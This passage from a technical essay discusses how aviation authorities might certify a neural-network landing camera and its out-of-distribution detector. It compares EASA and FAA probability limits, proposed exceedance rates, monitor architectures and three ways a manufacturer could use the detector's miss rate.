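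The most serious difference is that an OOD detector is meant to catch images from outside the distribution the bound depends on. The precedent therefore gives good support to the landing camera's error rate on familiar inputs and to its false alarm rate. It gives some support to a miss rate for heavy fog or low sun, if engineers define those conditions and sample them properly, but none to a miss rate for conditions that nobody has recorded.

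### Positions on quantifying learned components

Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. They expected a joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to appear that year. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal for AI.

Before that, in March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, which covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. According to Dalla Corte, EASA anticipates that applicants will estimate failure probabilities from a model's performance metrics, add a margin for unseen data, and provide a fallback for inputs outside the design conditions. The paper allows no reduction in the assurance level and, for now, excludes systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA is therefore open to estimated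 failure probabilities for learned components, but only where a wrong estimate would have limited consequences.

In their report on the joint EASA and Daedalean project, which ran in 2020 and 2021, Cima and colleagues also consider an OOD detector open to the same kind of statistical analysis as the network it monitors. They want the probabilities of false and missed outputs to feed into the overall safety analysis. The report was reissued in January 2024 and isn't binding.

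Under their failure conditions, wrong traffic guidance is minor if the crew is warned. Without a warning, it is major, or hazardous if another aircraft poses a threat. A timely alarm can therefore move an event from hazardous, which has a limit of 10⁻⁷, to minor, which has a reference value of 10⁻³. The public report leaves out the fault tree, where the alarm's miss probability would have to appear.

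Cima and colleagues, however, do not accept a monitor as a reason to develop the network less rigorously. They criticize a 2017 industry standard, ASTM F3269, in which a trusted monitor switches off an untrusted function and hands control to a simple backup. A safe backup may not exist, since an aircraft can't always stop. The monitor may also need to be as complex as the function it watches to recognize danger. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the function's failures, which could still be frequent. Cima and colleagues assign a high assurance level to the network, tracking software and OOD monitor as a group, and leave to future work whether a manufacturer could claim credit for such an arrangement.

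The conversion formulas in Dalla Corte's 2026 thesis come closest to giving an hourly rate, but its main method instead uses the "exceedance rate", the share of test inputs on which the model's error exceeds a safety threshold. The table compares the thesis's proposed limits with the FAA's.

| Severity | Largest exceedance rate, before subtracting a margin for unseen data | FAA limit per flight hour |
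|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% | 10⁻³, for reference only |
| Major | 5% | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | 3% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | 1% | 10⁻⁹ |

From the top row to the bottom, the exceedance limit tightens tenfold and the FAA's limit a millionfold, so the percentages are clearly not hourly rates in another unit. In the thesis, Dalla Corte presents the percentages as constraints on the learned component, to be combined with monitoring, fallback functions and human oversight. Random hardware failures are checked separately. Dalla Corte also questions whether limits designed for hardware suit AI.

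Even estimating the percentages takes a lot of data. The thesis requires 99.99 percent confidence in the margin for unseen data. A margin of one percentage point at that confidence takes about 50,000 independent test inputs under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound.

The study by Paul and colleagues, which the FAA sponsored and published in July 2026, relies more on structured argument than on rates. It doesn't represent FAA policy. It uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards don't suit. Under these properties, developers must show that the requirements capture what the system should do, that the software meets them, and that anything else in the software has no unacceptable effect. Each claim rests on premises that need evidence, but the study doesn't prescribe what kind.

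A network can always get a new image wrong, so Paul and colleagues let other parts of the aircraft deal with the consequences. Three cameras feed three networks, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This is a sensible protection against scattered errors, but networks trained on the same images could still give the same wrong answer. An authority would therefore still need a number for how often that happens, with some evidence to support it. Paul and colleagues also concede that, for systems like this one, it is hard to prove that developers have identified every failure condition.

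### What a number can't prove by itself

Even if an authority accepts M as a legitimate quantity, the FAA treats a calculation that meets its limits as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. For a condition that must be extremely improbable, it considers quantitative analysis alone generally insufficient because the data and methods are too uncertain. A calculated 10⁻⁹ also fails if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur, so one documented case of a similar camera misleading a crew could outweigh the calculation.

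If a wrong position counts as a failure, it can have a probability, but it also comes under the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. A manufacturer usually can't avoid this rule by showing that the failure is dangerous only in rare weather. The FAA makes an exception for environmental conditions that are themselves extremely remote, around 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The exposure rate in the worked case is 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times too high for this exception. The camera would therefore need another safeguard, independent of both the runway finder and the detector, whatever the value of M.

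Certification depends less on the calculated rate when the failure condition is less severe. For a hazardous condition, the FAA usually expects both quantitative and qualitative analysis. For a major condition in a complex system without redundancy, a qualitative study of how each function could fail may be enough if it is supported by failure rates and an analysis of how many faults the system detects. A reasonably well-supported missed detection rate would fit into that study.

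### Three uses of the number

A manufacturer could submit the miss rate as compliance evidence, use it as a design target without claiming credit for it, or leave it out and report only how often alarms interrupt the guidance. The table applies each choice to the worked case, where the limit for major failure conditions is 10⁻⁵ and the FAA allows up to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Use | Share of unsafe errors assumed to go without an alarm | Calculated rate per approach | What the manufacturer needs |
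|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance evidence | 5% on unfamiliar inputs, 95% on familiar ones | 2.45 × 10⁻⁵ | Accepted exposure rates and enough representative encounters |
| Design target | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | A testable detection requirement and another safeguard that meets the limit |
| Availability figure | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Alarm rates from ordinary flights and another safeguard that meets the limit |

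#### Compliance evidence

The rate equation's structure shouldn't be controversial. When a system protects against an event such as a cargo fire or a gust, the FAA relates the system's required reliability to both the probability of the event and the probability that the protection fails. For the landing camera, the event is an out-of-distribution encounter, and the protection fails when the detector misses it.

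The circular's wording on alerts is a bigger obstacle. If the safety analysis relies on the crew responding to an alert, the FAA says the manufacturer should verify that the sensors and logic can "always detect the situations" that call for it. Taken literally, this rules out any detector that sometimes misses. Elsewhere in the circular, the FAA asks for monitoring that will "maximize the probability of detecting" genuine failures, which suggests that it tolerates some misses. A manufacturer should settle with the agency whether some misses are acceptable before paying for thousands of test encounters.

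It would also have to show that the test encounters represent those in service, that M accounts for any tendency of the runway finder and detector to fail together, and that the detector's software meets the assurance level required for the function. The most promising first application is a major failure condition with a short list of defined hazards, such as a dirty lens or low sun, that engineers can stage repeatedly. The equation would still have to include unrecorded conditions, on the assumption that the detector misses all of them.

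#### A design target with no credit

Here the developers write a requirement, such as an alarm within 3 seconds in 95 percent of encounters with heavy fog, and test the detector against it. The fault tree assumes that the detector catches nothing, so a hidden failure of the detector doesn't increase the calculated rate of unsafe errors without an alarm.

Another safeguard has to reduce the rate from 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour to the limit. An independent check against satellite navigation would need to catch about 97 percent of unsafe errors to reach 10⁻⁵. It could miss only one in 3,100 to meet the hazardous limit. The manufacturer could also restrict the camera to approaches on which the pilots can see the runway, which might put the failure condition in a less severe class.

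Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system from 2020 whose designers didn't trust its OOD detector to enforce safety. A neural network finds the runway centerline. The OOD detector can stop the aircraft, but satellite and inertial navigation can also stop it if it strays too far, and a conventional vision program can stop it if its result differs from the network's. Kläs and colleagues recommended a similar approach for cars.

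The FAA also exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability limits, because so many factors can lead to a cabin evacuation that the agency found no calculated probability anyone could defend. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The regulation itself grants this exemption, so the maker of an OOD detector couldn't simply claim it. But the exemption shows that a safety feature can be mandatory without a calculated probability in the fault tree.

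For a first landing camera, this is probably the most realistic choice. The manufacturer keeps whatever protection the detector provides, and the approval doesn't depend on a miss rate for conditions that nobody can sample.

#### An availability figure only

The manufacturer could report only how often alarms remove the guidance, without making any claim about detection. The authority can check that figure against service records within months.

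The manufacturer has to produce this figure because the FAA wants unwanted alerts assessed regardless of any credit for detection. Cima and colleagues classify spurious traffic alerts below 300 feet as major because they add workload during takeoff or landing. In the worked case, alarms during encounters alone switch off the landing camera's guidance on 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches, which is 95 times the limit if each loss counts as major.

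With no claimed benefit to offset that drawback, the manufacturer would have little reason to connect the detector to the cockpit. It could log the flags for engineers instead. The crew would lose no guidance, and the engineers would learn which conditions to add to the training data.
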